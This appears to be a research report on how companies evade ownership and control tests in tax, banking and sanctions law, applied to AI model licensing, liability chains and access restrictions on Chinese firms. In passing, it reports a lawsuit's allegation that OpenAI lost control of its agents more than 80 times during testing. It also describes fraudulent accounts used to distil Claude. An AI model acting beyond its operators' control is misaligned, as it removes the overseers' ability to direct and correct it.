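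The case ended without a trial, so no court decided whether Google had supplied a defective part. Duffy of CNN reported that Garcia settled with Character Technologies, its founders and Google in January 2026, and that the defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, found no admission of liability in the court filings, and the companies did not disclose the terms. The court dismissed Garcia's case but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST.

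Under the Florida court's reasoning, L has supplied T with a component, because T holds L's weights. If L's model was sound until T retrained it, L would be liable only if it had taken a substantial part in T's work. This discourages L from helping T choose the data and test the result, because that help would make L easier to sue, even though it could make T's version safer. H sells the same service to anyone who pays, so it looks more like Twitter than Google unless it builds a special system for T.

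### Suits against several OpenAI companies

Outsiders often can't tell which company in a group did what, so they sue several. In June 2026, Florida's attorney general sued five OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman. *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026) alleges that they misled the public about ChatGPT's safety, and describes a different role for each company. The law firm Edelson PC named Altman and four of the same companies in a private suit, *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026).

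California's attorney general sued in November over the July attack on Hugging Face. The suit, *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, names two companies as defendants and leaves room for up to 100 more.

| OpenAI company | Role, according to Florida | Florida | California | Jane Doe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit parent; sets the safety mission and publishes rules for the models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
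| OpenAI Group PBC | Main for-profit company; builds and markets ChatGPT | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Holdings, LLC | Owns the core intellectual property | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI Global, LLC | Direct parent of OpenAI OpCo | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI OpCo, LLC | Develops and sells ChatGPT; manages subscriptions | Yes | No | Yes |

Florida's case is stronger against some of the five defendants than others. Florida accuses OpCo of running ChatGPT and the Foundation of setting the rules for it, so each would answer for its own conduct. The case against Global rests mostly on the benefit Global gets from owning OpCo, and courts don't usually hold a shareholder liable for that alone.

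The number of defendants can also affect the penalty. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two companies, the penalty would be $400,000. If it counted 80 by each of the five companies in Florida's suit, the penalty would be $1 million.

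Either amount would be trivial for a group valued at more than $850 billion in Florida's complaint, although a court could find many more violations by counting misled customers. The court orders California wants may matter more, since they would make OpenAI stop the practices at issue. For those orders to work, California needs to sue the companies that can change how OpenAI tests its models.

### What contracts can and can't do

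Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model, tool or service for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. This requirement is one of the high-risk rules that EU lawmakers have postponed.

Providers of general-purpose models, apart from some open-source developers, must already give documentation to companies that build products on those models. The French chatbot business could arguably ask for L's documentation, but it would describe the model before T changed it. T is not a provider, so it doesn't have to document its changes. For high-risk systems, Article 25(4) should help fill this gap, but the chatbot business buys from H, which would have to get the details from T.

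Other terms are voluntary. L's licence can forbid certain uses, and L can end the licence if T ignores the ban. L can also ask T for an indemnity, a promise to cover L's losses. Suppose T has promised to indemnify L in full, and the injured user collects all €3 million from L. If T has only €500,000 and no insurance, L still bears €2.5 million. L could have reduced this risk by also requiring T to buy insurance.

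None of this affects the user, because the European Union's directive does not let a contract limit a company's liability to an injured person. A disclaimer in L's licence or in the chatbot's terms of use would not defeat the claim.

Public duties work in much the same way. If the law requires L to test the model, L can pay T to run the safety tests, but the duty stays with L. A regulator can still penalise L if T does the tests badly, and L can then sue T for breach of contract.

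Sometimes, however, the law makes a duty depend on a contract. If L's licence clearly excludes the EU, a company that builds the model into a product there can become the provider in L's place. But under the product liability directive, L's permission to fine-tune may keep L liable for T's changes. L's lawyers would therefore have to consider both laws when drafting the licence.

### Kimi's licence and Cursor

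Model licences can also have numerical thresholds. According to Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the public licence for Moonshot's model requires companies with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to credit the model. Such a threshold raises the same problem as the revenue thresholds in state law. If a licence counted only the revenue of the company that signed it, P could restart the count at zero by putting its product in a new subsidiary. Counting affiliates' users and revenue would prevent this.

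Cursor did not credit Kimi when it launched Composer 2, the coding model it had built on Kimi K2.5, in March 2026. It should have done so if the public licence applied and Cursor's monthly revenue was above $20 million. But Moonshot congratulated Cursor on the launch and, in a statement reproduced by Willison, called Cursor's access part of an authorised commercial partnership. Moonshot did not describe the terms, which may have differed from the public licence, so the missing credit does not prove that Cursor broke its licence. Cursor used Kimi K2.5 again for Composer 2.5 in May, according to Digital Applied.

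A credit clause exists for the developer's benefit, so the developer can waive it. Cursor's customers had the most use for the name of the base model, but they had no say in Moonshot's terms. A law requiring companies to name their base model would protect customers better, because Moonshot and Cursor could not agree to waive it.

Keeping a supplier's name secret might not protect it from a lawsuit in the EU. Under the product liability directive, an injured person has three years to sue from when they knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and the identity of the liable company. The right to compensation normally expires after ten years.

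### Beyond the next contract

L has a contract with T, T with H, and H with the chatbot business. Each company may know little about anyone further along the chain. Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh, who study accountability in software supply chains, called this limit the "accountability horizon" in 2023.

L can require T to include certain terms in its contract with H, such as a duty to keep logs and report serious incidents. If H ignores them, L will usually have to ask T to enforce that contract, and T may not want to quarrel with the company that runs its model. L would do better to sign a direct agreement with H. That is practical when there is one fine-tuner and one host, but not when thousands of companies have downloaded a developer's weights.

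T and H can also help each other. T should insist on the right to make H immediately stop serving a faulty version, because otherwise T could remain liable for a model it can't withdraw. H should ask for T's test results, so it knows what to filter and can tell the chatbot business how T's version differs from L's.

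## How have companies evaded ownership tests in tax, banking and sanctions law?

Companies have usually evaded ownership tests by giving up shares or votes on paper while keeping control in practice. Some instead kept their ownership but changed the business so that the legal definition no longer covered it. Both methods are well documented in American tax, banking and sanctions law. Courts and regulators often responded by asking who really had control, but Congress sometimes took decades to close a gap.

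### Tax: half the votes for a friendly investor

Before 1962, Americans who owned a foreign company generally paid US tax on its profits only when the money reached them, so they could let profits build up in a low-tax country. The Revenue Act of 1962 changed this for "controlled foreign corporations", in which US shareholders held more than 50% of the voting power. Only Americans with at least 10% of the votes counted as US shareholders, and they now had to pay tax each year on their share of certain kinds of income, even if the company paid them nothing.

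The rule did not cover a foreign company in which Americans held exactly half the votes. Several companies therefore created preferred shares (which pay a fixed dividend before ordinary shareholders receive anything), gave these shares half the votes, and sold them to foreigners.

Garlock, an American maker of gaskets and seals, did this with its subsidiary in Panama. Its president explained the plan to the board in December 1962. According to the Tax Court's opinion, published on Tax Notes, the company proposed to pass half the votes to "foreigners who will not have any interest in exercising their vote independently".

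In *Garlock, Inc. v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1973), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against Garlock and upheld a Treasury regulation that let officials disregard the votes attached to a class of shares under three conditions. The class had to have a much larger share of the votes than of the earnings, its holders had to be failing to vote independently, and a principal purpose of the arrangement had to be avoiding the tax.

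The new shareholders had 50% of the votes but received only $8,000 a year, less than 5% of the subsidiary's 1964 profit. Garlock's officers always had a majority on the board. After a year, the investors could make the subsidiary buy back their shares for what they had paid, so they had little reason to fight over how it was run. The president's report made the purpose of the arrangement clear.

In December 1962, Hans Kraus and his family sold half the votes in their Liechtenstein company to friends and relatives for less than $25,000. The company reprinted out-of-print works and made about $227,000 that year. The buyers included two infant sons of the company's chief executive, who could vote their shares for them. In *Kraus v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1974), the Second Circuit found no sign that any of the new shareholders had ever dissented at a meeting. The company could also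 buy out a troublesome shareholder at the original price on three months' notice.

The preferred shareholders all sold their shares on the same day in 1965, for what they had paid. By that November the company's net worth had grown from about $250,000 to $2.8 million. People who really controlled half of such a company would be unlikely to sell at that price.

The U.S. Tax Court's *Weiskopf, Edwin C., Estate of, et al. v. Comm* (1975) concerned a shareholder with no such personal ties. Edwin Weiskopf and his son, Edwin Whitehead, owned Technicon, which made a scientific instrument called the AutoAnalyzer. They set up a British company, Ininco, to sell it abroad. Their British lawyer wanted outsiders to hold some of the votes so that Ininco could avoid a British tax. He first suggested eleven equal shareholders, but he said the idea horrified the two men. They also rejected giving an outsider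 51% but accepted 50%.

The outsider was Romney, a subsidiary of a publicly owned British investment company. Romney invested £25,000, more than the Americans did, in return for half the votes and a 12.5% dividend. But Ininco sold only one product line, AutoAnalyzers, which it bought from another company the two men controlled, and it had no contract for supplies beyond its current orders. If Romney disagreed with them, the two men could stop the supply and leave Ininco with nothing to sell. When Britain abolished the tax break, they decided to close Ininco, and Romney had no practical choice but to agree.

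The court held that the Americans had kept control. Weiskopf suggests that dependence on a supplier can count towards control, which matters if L can't run its model without one cloud company's servers. But the judge accepted that independent companies might agree to such an arrangement, and treated it as evidence of control only alongside other evidence, such as Romney's limited claim on the profits.

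### Why CCA won

Controls Company of America (CCA) tried just as openly to escape the 1962 rule, by giving half the votes in a Swiss subsidiary to five investors, including a University of Wisconsin trust. The U.S. Tax Court ruled for the company in *CCA, Inc., et al. v. Comm* (1975), the same year as Weiskopf, because CCA had given up real power over the subsidiary.

The Swiss company had ten directors, five for each side. Swiss companies commonly gave the chairman a casting vote, but CCA left this out. Any two of the investors' directors could sign contracts that bound the company. The investors' representatives asked questions at shareholder meetings, and at one board meeting they outnumbered CCA's directors five to two. CCA had no right to buy the investors out. Its treasurer had told a broker to remove a clause about selling the shares back, because it would in effect have given CCA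 that right.

| | Garlock | Kraus | Weiskopf | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the other half of the votes | Investors chosen to vote with Garlock | Relatives, friends and business associates | One unrelated British company | Five unrelated investors |
| Board | Garlock majority | Under the family's control | Evenly split | Evenly split |
| What kept the investors in line | A fixed return and the right to their money back | Buyout at the original price | Control of the only product line | No significant restriction |
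| Winner | Tax authority | Tax authority | Tax authority | Taxpayer |

Neither the purpose of the transaction nor the price explains why CCA won and the other companies lost. The court said there was nothing improper about giving up control to avoid a tax, provided the company really gave it up. CCA won even though its investors had paid less than half of what the subsidiary was worth.

CCA was still a close case. At three shareholder meetings, a lawyer from CCA's own law firm represented the university trust. Before issuing the shares, CCA had moved the subsidiary's stakes in its manufacturing companies to a Dutch company that CCA wholly owned. The court treated this as evidence that CCA feared losing control. That seems right, but the transfer also left CCA sharing control of a much smaller business than before. P could do something similar by moving L's weights and researchers to a sister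 company before selling half of L.

### Counting value as well as votes

Preferred shares let a company hand over votes without handing over much of its wealth. In 1963 Koehring, an American manufacturer, gave an English company 55% of the votes in a subsidiary through preferred shares with a face value of $440,000, according to a court opinion on Justia. Under a test based only on votes, tax officials had to investigate whether the votes in each arrangement were real.

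Congress changed the test in 1986. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definition of controlled foreign corporation* (2002) covers any foreign company in which US shareholders own more than 50% of the votes or of the total value of the stock. Garlock had told the appeals court that the Treasury originally proposed a test of this kind, but Congress adopted only the part based on votes.

Kraus would have been an easy case if the test had counted share value. The preferred shareholders could expect to get back little more than their original investment, which was less than 1% of the company's net worth in November 1965, so nobody would have needed to examine their relationship to the family. CCA would probably have lost too, even though it shared control, because its shares represented more than half of the Swiss company's value.

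That is a reasonable result for a tax on profits, since CCA would have received most of them. It is less suitable for safety duties, because an investor entitled to most of L's profits but without votes can't make L test a model or delay a release. A safety law would still need a control test to decide who should do that work.

### Banking: one bank instead of two

*That Which We Call a Bank* (Omarova and Tahyar, 2011) traces how Congress regulated companies that own banks. The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 restricted their purchases of banks in other states and their ownership of unrelated businesses. The Act's main target was Transamerica, which owned banks in several western states along with a fish packer and taxi companies.

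The Act applied to a company that held at least 25% of the voting shares in each of two or more banks, or that controlled the election of most of their directors. It left out companies with only one bank. The Federal Reserve objected, but small-town bankers and businesses wanted to keep combining a local bank with other local firms, and supporters of the bill feared losing votes in Congress.

At first the exemption mattered little. There were about 117 one-bank holding companies in 1956, 550 by 1965 and more than 890 by the end of 1969, when their banks held 43% of deposits in insured commercial banks. Thirty-four large banks, including the six largest in the country, had set up one-bank holding companies or announced plans to do so by the end of 1968. A one-bank holding company could expand into insurance, real estate and other businesses that the Act closed to companies with two small banks.

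Congress ended the exemption in 1970 but let existing companies continue for ten years any activities they had lawfully carried on since mid-1968. The ten-year allowance made the law easier to pass, but it also rewarded many of the companies that had used the exemption.

The 1970 law also let the Federal Reserve treat a company as a bank's owner if it had a "controlling influence" over the bank's management or policies, even with less than 25% of the shares. Omarova and Tahyar report that a 10% stake has often been enough for such a finding.

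A company can also respond to an ownership rule by actually selling its stake. The 1956 Act had exempted a large family trust, the Alfred I. duPont estate, which controlled several banks and a Florida railway. In 1966 Congress extended the Act to long-term trusts like this one. The trust then sold its stake in the banks and kept the railway. The sale freed it from regulation under the Act and separated banking from other business, as Congress had wanted.

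### Banks that were not legally banks

The next gap was in the definition of a bank, not in how much of one a company owned. The 1956 Act had defined a bank by its charter, its official permission to operate. In 1966 Congress narrowed the definition to institutions that took demand deposits, which customers can withdraw at any time. In 1970 it added that a bank must also make commercial loans.

Congress apparently made the 1970 change to help one company, whose Boston trust bank did not make commercial loans. Few people expected it to have much effect. But because the definition required both activities, a company could own an insured bank and escape the Act if the bank dropped one of them. A retailer, for example, could own a bank that took checking deposits and lent to shoppers, as long as it did not lend to businesses.

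These institutions became known as nonbank banks. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, they began to attract attention around 1980. A lower ownership threshold would not have helped, because the legal question was whether the subsidiary was a bank, and a parent could openly own all of a nonbank bank.

In 1984, the Federal Reserve tried to solve the problem by regulation, defining demand deposits and commercial loans more broadly. The Supreme Court rejected the new definitions in 1986 because they went beyond the words of the Act. In Garlock, the phrase "voting power" was broad enough for the Treasury to look at real control. The Federal Reserve had less room because Congress had named two specific activities.

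The U.S. Congress' *Competitive Equality Banking Act of 1987* (1987) addressed the gap seventeen years after the change that created it. Under the act, any institution with federally insured deposits counted as a bank unless it fell under a listed exemption.

Existing nonbank banks could continue operating under restrictions, and the dispute shifted to what those restrictions meant. A year later, Senator William Proxmire (1988) complained to the Federal Reserve's chairman, Alan Greenspan, that the nonbank banks were trying to undo their defeat in Congress through regulators' interpretations of the law.

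One of the exemptions covers industrial loan companies, state-chartered lenders that can have federal deposit insurance. A commercial company, even a large one, can own such a lender without becoming a bank holding company if, for example, the lender does not take demand deposits or has no more than $100 million in assets.

### The Federal Reserve's sliding scale

"Controlling influence" is a flexible test, but an investor with 12% of a bank may struggle to predict the result. In 2020 the Federal Reserve adopted presumptions that combine voting shares with other ties. The larger the stake, the less business the investor and the bank can do together before the Federal Reserve presumes control.

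| Investor's share of the votes | Business between the two that triggers the presumption, as a share of the company's revenue or expenses |
|---|---|
| 5% to just under 10% | 10% or more |
| 10% to just under 15% | 5% or more |
| 15% to just under 25% | 2% or more |

Other ties can also trigger a presumption of control. An investor with 5% of the votes triggers one if it supplies a quarter of the directors. An investor with a third of the company's total equity triggers one even if it has few votes, which makes an arrangement like the one in Kraus harder to use. Companies can try to rebut these presumptions with evidence.

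The rule also covers recent sales. A company that controlled another within the past two years normally still counts as controlling it if it keeps at least 15% of the votes. Under a similar rule for AI developers, if P sold most of L but kept 20%, it would usually remain L's affiliate for two years, and the regulator would not have to find a secret agreement with the buyers. P's sale of 51% of L would not change its status, because P would keep far more than 25%.

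This is a good compromise between a fixed line and an open-ended inquiry. Companies know in advance which facts will count against them, but they can't escape the rule simply by cutting a stake from 25% to 24%. The thresholds would need adjusting for AI, because a laboratory may spend most of its money with one cloud company. A rule that presumed control at 10% of expenses could treat many ordinary suppliers with small stakes as owners.

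### Sanctions: the 50% rule

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs sanctions and keeps lists of people and companies whose assets are frozen and with whom Americans generally may not deal. OFAC's revised guidance on ownership, published in 2014, extends these restrictions to any company in which listed persons together own 50% or more, directly or indirectly, even if the company itself is not listed.

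Before the 2014 revision, OFAC did not add together the stakes of different listed owners, according to an article on JD Supra. Two listed partners could each own 49% of a company, 98% in total, and the company would remain unrestricted.

Kharon, a company that sells data on sanctions risks, gives an example for the export-control version of the rule, which uses the same arithmetic. Two listed owners hold 35% and 15% of company C, for a total of 50%, so C is restricted. C owns 50% of company D. Because C counts as a restricted owner, its whole stake counts, and D is restricted too, even though the listed owners' economic share of D is only 25%.

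The same method can miss a much larger interest. Suppose a listed owner holds 49% of company E, so E is unrestricted. The owner also holds 49% of company F, and E holds the other 51%. Because E is unrestricted, its stake in F is not counted towards the listed owner's 49%, and F is unrestricted too. But the listed owner's economic share of F is about 74% (49% plus 49% of 51%).

| Company | Who owns it | Listed owners' economic share | Restricted? |
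|---|---|---|---|
| C | Listed owners, 35% and 15% | 50% | Yes |
| D | C, 50% | 25% | Yes |
| E | Listed owner, 49% | 49% | No |
| F | Listed owner, 49%; E, 51% | 74% | No |

The 50% rule does not restrict companies such as E and F, though OFAC warns Americans to be careful with them and can add them to the list by name. The advantage of the rule is that a bank can check a customer with a share register and some arithmetic.

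### Deripaska's stake in En+

The best-documented sale that cut an owner's stake below 50% had the government's agreement. In April 2018, OFAC sanctioned the Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska and companies linked to him, including En+, which controlled the aluminium producer Rusal, and the price of aluminium rose sharply. After eight months of negotiations, the U.S. Treasury Department (2018) told Congress it intended to lift the sanctions on En+, Rusal and a power company, but not on Deripaska.

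Deripaska's share of En+ would fall from about 70% to 44.95%, and he would receive no cash. VTB, a Russian state bank, would take some of his shares as collateral for debts, and he would give others to a charity. The Swiss trader Glencore would swap its Rusal shares for a direct stake in En+.

Besides applying the 50% ownership line, the Treasury limited Deripaska's control of En+. He could vote no more than 35% of the shares, and a trust would vote the rest of his stake the same way as the majority of the other shareholders. Independent people would vote the shares held by VTB and by several shareholders with family or professional ties to him. He could nominate no more than four of the twelve directors, and En+ had to send OFAC its board minutes and a monthly certificate that it was following the agreement.

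These terms resemble the facts that decided the tax cases. OFAC tried to ensure that the new owners were more like CCA's investors than the Kraus family's friends. It could demand this because En+ was on the sanctions list by name, so selling shares was not enough to lift the sanctions on the company.

Neal, Waters and colleagues (2019), in *Letter from House Chairs Neal Waters Engel Schiff Cummings Nadler and Thompson*, raised several concerns about the deal with the Treasury Secretary. OFAC lifted the sanctions on 27 January 2019. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 2019/05* (2019), from a research institute at the Bank of Finland, observed that the sale had little effect on the Russian government's ties to the companies. Because shares went to a state bank, the deal could hardly have reduced the Kremlin's influence over En+, even if it reduced Deripaska's.

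### Wives, children and nephews

Other transfers took place without OFAC's agreement. OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) describes an oligarch who moved his private jet into a trust for his wife and kept flying in it. Vladimir Potanin, one of Russia's richest men, transferred a Cypriot company to four foundations in Liechtenstein, each benefiting one of his young children. OFAC concluded that he still had an interest in the foundations and stopped them from moving money through American banks. It added the foundations and the company to its list in June 2024.

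OFAC recommends checking whether the buyer paid a fair price, had experience with that kind of property and had close ties to the seller. It also looks at the timing of the transfer and whether the listed person stayed involved. No single factor is decisive. In June 2025 OFAC fined GVA Capital, a San Francisco investment firm, about $216 million for managing an oligarch's money through his nephew and failing to comply with a subpoena.

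The law firm Davis Polk argues that the 2026 guidance undermines the 50% rule. The firm had understood OFAC's earlier warnings about sham sales to mean cases in which the seller secretly kept ownership. The new guidance suggests that continued influence or benefit may be enough. Davis Polk also notes that honest sales often happen soon after a person is sanctioned, that wealthy people set up family trusts for many reasons, and that OFAC gives no examples of how to clear a suspicious transfer.

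Davis Polk makes a fair complaint about notice when it says that OFAC imposed penalties or settlements on companies that had taken legal advice based on the published rule. But a rule that let Potanin put a company out of reach of sanctions by naming his children as beneficiaries would be hard to defend. OFAC could reduce the uncertainty by publishing examples of sales it accepts, much as the Tax Court explained why CCA had won.

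### Control tests in the EU and the UK

EU and UK sanctions explicitly extend to companies that a listed person controls without owning half, such as by having the power to appoint most of the directors. LexBlog's *Sanctions Compliance Beyond the 50% Rule* gives the example of Evraz, a steel and mining company. Roman Abramovich directly owned less than 50% of it, but his shares and those of close associates together allowed him to appoint directors. The UK authorities concluded that he had effective control. Under the American 50% rule, his associates' shares would have counted only if the associates were also listed.

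The Russian state oil company Rosneft held just under 50% of Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner. The EU sanctioned Nayara by name in 2025. A government that names a company does not need an ownership threshold, but it has to identify each company first.

The UK's test can also be too broad. In *Mints v National Bank Trust* (2023), an English appeal judge suggested that a literal reading might make President Putin the controller of every company in Russia. Later judges have preferred a narrower reading. A control test for AI would need similar limits, or a government with broad powers over business might count as an affiliate of every laboratory in its country.

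Both kinds of test depend on knowing who the owners are. *Why Sanctions Failed to Restrain Russia's Oligarchs* (Gelfand, 2026) reports that Jinhwan Kim of Stanford and his colleagues used an algorithm to trace the ownership of 71 companies controlled by Russian oligarchs. They found about 1,800 affiliates in 100 countries. Rosneft's annual report listed 22 subsidiaries, but the team found 632.

The share of these affiliates in tax havens rose from 5% in 2009 to 30% in 2023. Sanctioned companies in EU countries that required disclosure of true owners increased their tax-haven subsidiaries by 55% to 200% compared with those that did not face such rules. This is good evidence that companies move to avoid disclosure, but it does not measure how many owners sell shares to bring their stakes just below 50%. To measure that, researchers would have to count stakes on both sides of the 50% threshold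 and see whether an unusual number cluster at 49%.

### Four patterns of evasion

| Pattern | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Selling down to just under the line | Garlock keeping exactly half the votes | Look at real control, or presume that control continues after a sale |
| Separating votes from value | The Kraus family selling half the votes for under $25,000 | Count either votes or value |
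| Redefining the regulated activity | Banks that stopped making commercial loans | Widen the definition |
| Using nominees | Potanin's foundations for his children | Ask who still directs or benefits from the property |

Companies often combine these methods. Kraus kept half the votes, gave the other half to people he trusted and made sure their shares carried little of the company's value. A rule that blocked only one method would have left him others.

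The court cases include only arrangements that officials noticed and challenged, so they don't show how common evasion is and probably under-represent carefully planned ones. Garlock's president, for example, put in writing that he wanted investors who would vote with the company, which a better-advised president would not have done. Regulators therefore need evidence that doesn't depend on written admissions, such as who sits on the board, how the new owners have voted and what they would receive if the company were sold.

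A control test would not stop a company from redefining its activity. The owners of the nonbank banks were known, but the Federal Reserve still could not regulate them. The test also would not stop a laboratory from keeping each of its models just below 10^26 operations.

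## How have ownership tests fared when applied to AI and other technology?

Ownership tests have worked poorly for AI, mainly because a company can use a model or a chip without owning it. Chinese companies have bought access to American models through subsidiaries in Singapore and have trained their own models on chips owned by other firms. The US government has responded to the second practice with a rule about who uses the chips.

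Most of the evidence comes from American attempts to keep technology away from Chinese companies. Those rules deny technology to buyers, whereas safety obligations require someone to do work, but under either a regulator has to find out which companies belong to the same group and what a company can do with technology it has only licensed or rented.

### Anthropic's 50% rule

Anthropic's terms had long prohibited the use of Claude in some regions, including China. Companies from those regions got around the ban by signing up through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025) therefore extended the ban to organisations whose ownership puts them under the control of such a region, wherever they operate. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there.

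Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel a company to share data or help the intelligence services, and that a foreign subsidiary can't easily resist that pressure. It also worried about distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a better model's answers.

Anthropic's policy combines a fixed ownership threshold with a control test. It clearly bans a subsidiary that is 51% Chinese-owned, and may also ban one that is 49% Chinese-owned if the minority owner controls it, but the announcement doesn't explain how Anthropic would decide. That vagueness is tolerable in a private company's terms, because Anthropic can usually turn a customer away without proving its case in court. A regulator that imposed fines on the same basis would rightly face more complaints.

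The policy would be harder to apply to licensed weights. Suppose a licensor included the policy in a licence, and a Chinese company bought 60% of the licensee a year later. The licensor could end the licence but could not take back the licensee's copy of the weights. It would therefore need to check who owned the licensee before delivering the model, and to require notice before any sale of the licensee.

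### The Singapore subsidiaries

In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Google were supplying AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Both developers confirmed it, according to The Next Web's *The Singapore side door*. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's "1260H" list of firms it accuses of ties to the Chinese military.

The sales were legal. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) explains that the 1260H list restricts what the US Department of Defense may buy but does not stop American companies from selling to the firms on it. Export controls restricted sales to mainland China, but a subsidiary registered in Singapore is a separate legal person in a country where these services were available.

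OpenAI said it blocked direct access from mainland China but served some Chinese-owned companies in places where it could enforce safeguards and watch for misuse. It told the *Financial Times* that nationality alone should not decide who gets access. In June it had suspended API access for users linked to Alibaba because it suspected distillation, and reported them to the US government.

Google said its services were available in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that forbid distillation, and admitted that a determined user could get around geographical limits. Anthropic had the strictest policy of the three, but Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups* reports that the company acknowledged that its ban was hard to enforce. A week before the article appeared, Anthropic announced further measures against Chinese firms that were evading the ban.

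Anthropic had good reason to be cautious about its own 50% ownership rule. In June it told Congress that it believed Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude. Alibaba has not commented. If the allegation is true, the rule made no difference, because a customer who lies about its identity will not supply an accurate list of shareholders.

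OpenAI caught its suspected distillers by how they used its model. Ownership information was still useful, because OpenAI had to work out that the accounts were connected to Alibaba. But it would have missed them if it had checked only where each customer was incorporated.

The reports led to calls for tighter rules. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former Biden administration official, argued that Chinese companies should not have access to the most advanced models, wherever they log in from. Later in July, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an investigation into Chinese theft of intellectual property and raised the possibility of sanctions. The announcement followed speculation that Moonshot had used American companies' technology to train its new model, Kimi K3.

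Developers' own defences may have had more effect than any ownership rule. In November, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that the Chinese developer Z.AI had missed its release date for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. An unnamed person familiar with the matter partly attributed the delay to better safeguards against distillation. A single anonymous source is weak evidence, but Z.AI would have had little reason to invent a delay.

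A subsidiary that uses a model through an API can pass on only the answers it receives, and the developer can monitor its requests. If L instead licensed its weights to a Singapore subsidiary, the subsidiary could send its parent the entire model, and L would see neither the transfer nor the parent's requests. L should therefore treat a licence to one company in a group as a licence to the whole group.

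### The June 2026 order

A month earlier, in June 2026, a US Commerce Department directive had led Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic restored access on 1 July after the department lifted the restrictions. A member of Singapore's parliament described the directive as an order barring foreign access and asked how the country would cope with more such orders. MDDI (2026), Singapore's digital ministry, replied that only a small share of its demand required frontier models and that it would keep several suppliers. A ban on all foreign access needs no ownership test, so subsidiaries cannot evade it, but it also cuts off customers with no connection to China. The directive worked quickly because Anthropic could switch off the service, whereas L could not switch off T's copy.

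### The Affiliates Rule

American export controls had the same gap for physical goods. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. American companies need a licence to sell them certain products. Until September 2025 the restrictions covered a listed company and its branches in the same country, but not its "legally distinct" affiliates. A listed company could therefore set up a subsidiary and buy through it.

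BIS often added the subsidiary to the list as well. But setting up a company is much easier than publishing a rule against it, so BIS was always behind. It gave this as a reason for the Affiliates Rule, published on 30 September 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). The rule automatically extended the restrictions to any foreign company owned 50% or more, in total, by listed organisations. It counts ownership stakes the same way as the Treasury's rule for sanctions.

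The most useful part of the Affiliates Rule for AI is its treatment of unknown ownership stakes. An exporter may know that a listed company owns part of its customer but be unable to find out how much. Under the rule, the exporter can't assume that the stake is below the 50% threshold.

| What the exporter knows | What it has to do |
|---|---|
| Listed companies own 50% or more | Follow the strictest restrictions that apply to any of those owners |
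| A listed company owns a significant minority stake, or shares directors with the customer | Investigate further before selling |
| A listed company owns an unknown share | Find out the share, apply for a licence or identify an exception |

An exporter that applies for a licence because it can't determine how much of a customer listed companies own must explain how it tried to find out. If BIS then finds that they own less than half, it returns the application and no licence is necessary. A buyer that wants the goods therefore has a reason to disclose who owns it. Exporters are liable for mistakes even if they were careful.

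This does not help when the owner is hidden. If a listed company holds its shares through a friend the exporter does not recognise, the exporter has no unknown percentage to investigate. Kharon notes that the rule also does not cover companies based in the United States, or companies that a listed organisation controls without owning half of them, and that restrictions pass only downwards, from a listed company to its subsidiaries. If BIS listed L, P would remain free to buy American chips, and so would L's sister companies unless L owned half of them. They could not lawfully act as a front for L, but BIS would have to prove that they had done so.

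The rule would not have stopped the Singapore sales on its own either. It applies to companies owned by organisations on the Entity List, a list of military end users or parts of the Treasury's sanctions list. It does not cover companies whose owners are only on the Pentagon's 1260H list.

The rule was in force for only six weeks. After trade talks with China, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended it from 10 November 2025 and was to let it return automatically a year later. Days before that deadline, the bureau filed *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), which prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. Kharon reports that Bessent had signalled the extension in September, citing efforts to reach a broader deal with China.

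So there is almost no evidence of how the Affiliates Rule works in practice. BIS estimated that suspending it for a year would spare exporters 245 licence applications. That figure does not include the time exporters would spend tracing their customers' shareholders, or the sales they would abandon because they could not trace them. The suspension also illustrates the risk that a government will trade away a safety rule affecting foreign companies for something unrelated to safety.

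L could adopt the rule's approach to unknown stakes without waiting for the government. Its licence could require T to disclose every owner with a stake above, say, 5%, and L could withhold the weights until T had done so.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

Companies may be able to avoid an ownership test on chip purchases by renting the chips instead. The United States required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, even if the chips were going to a third country. An Alibaba subsidiary in Malaysia therefore could not buy them there without a licence. But this test did not cover a Malaysian-owned company that bought the chips and rented them to Alibaba, because neither the buyer nor its parent had its headquarters in China.

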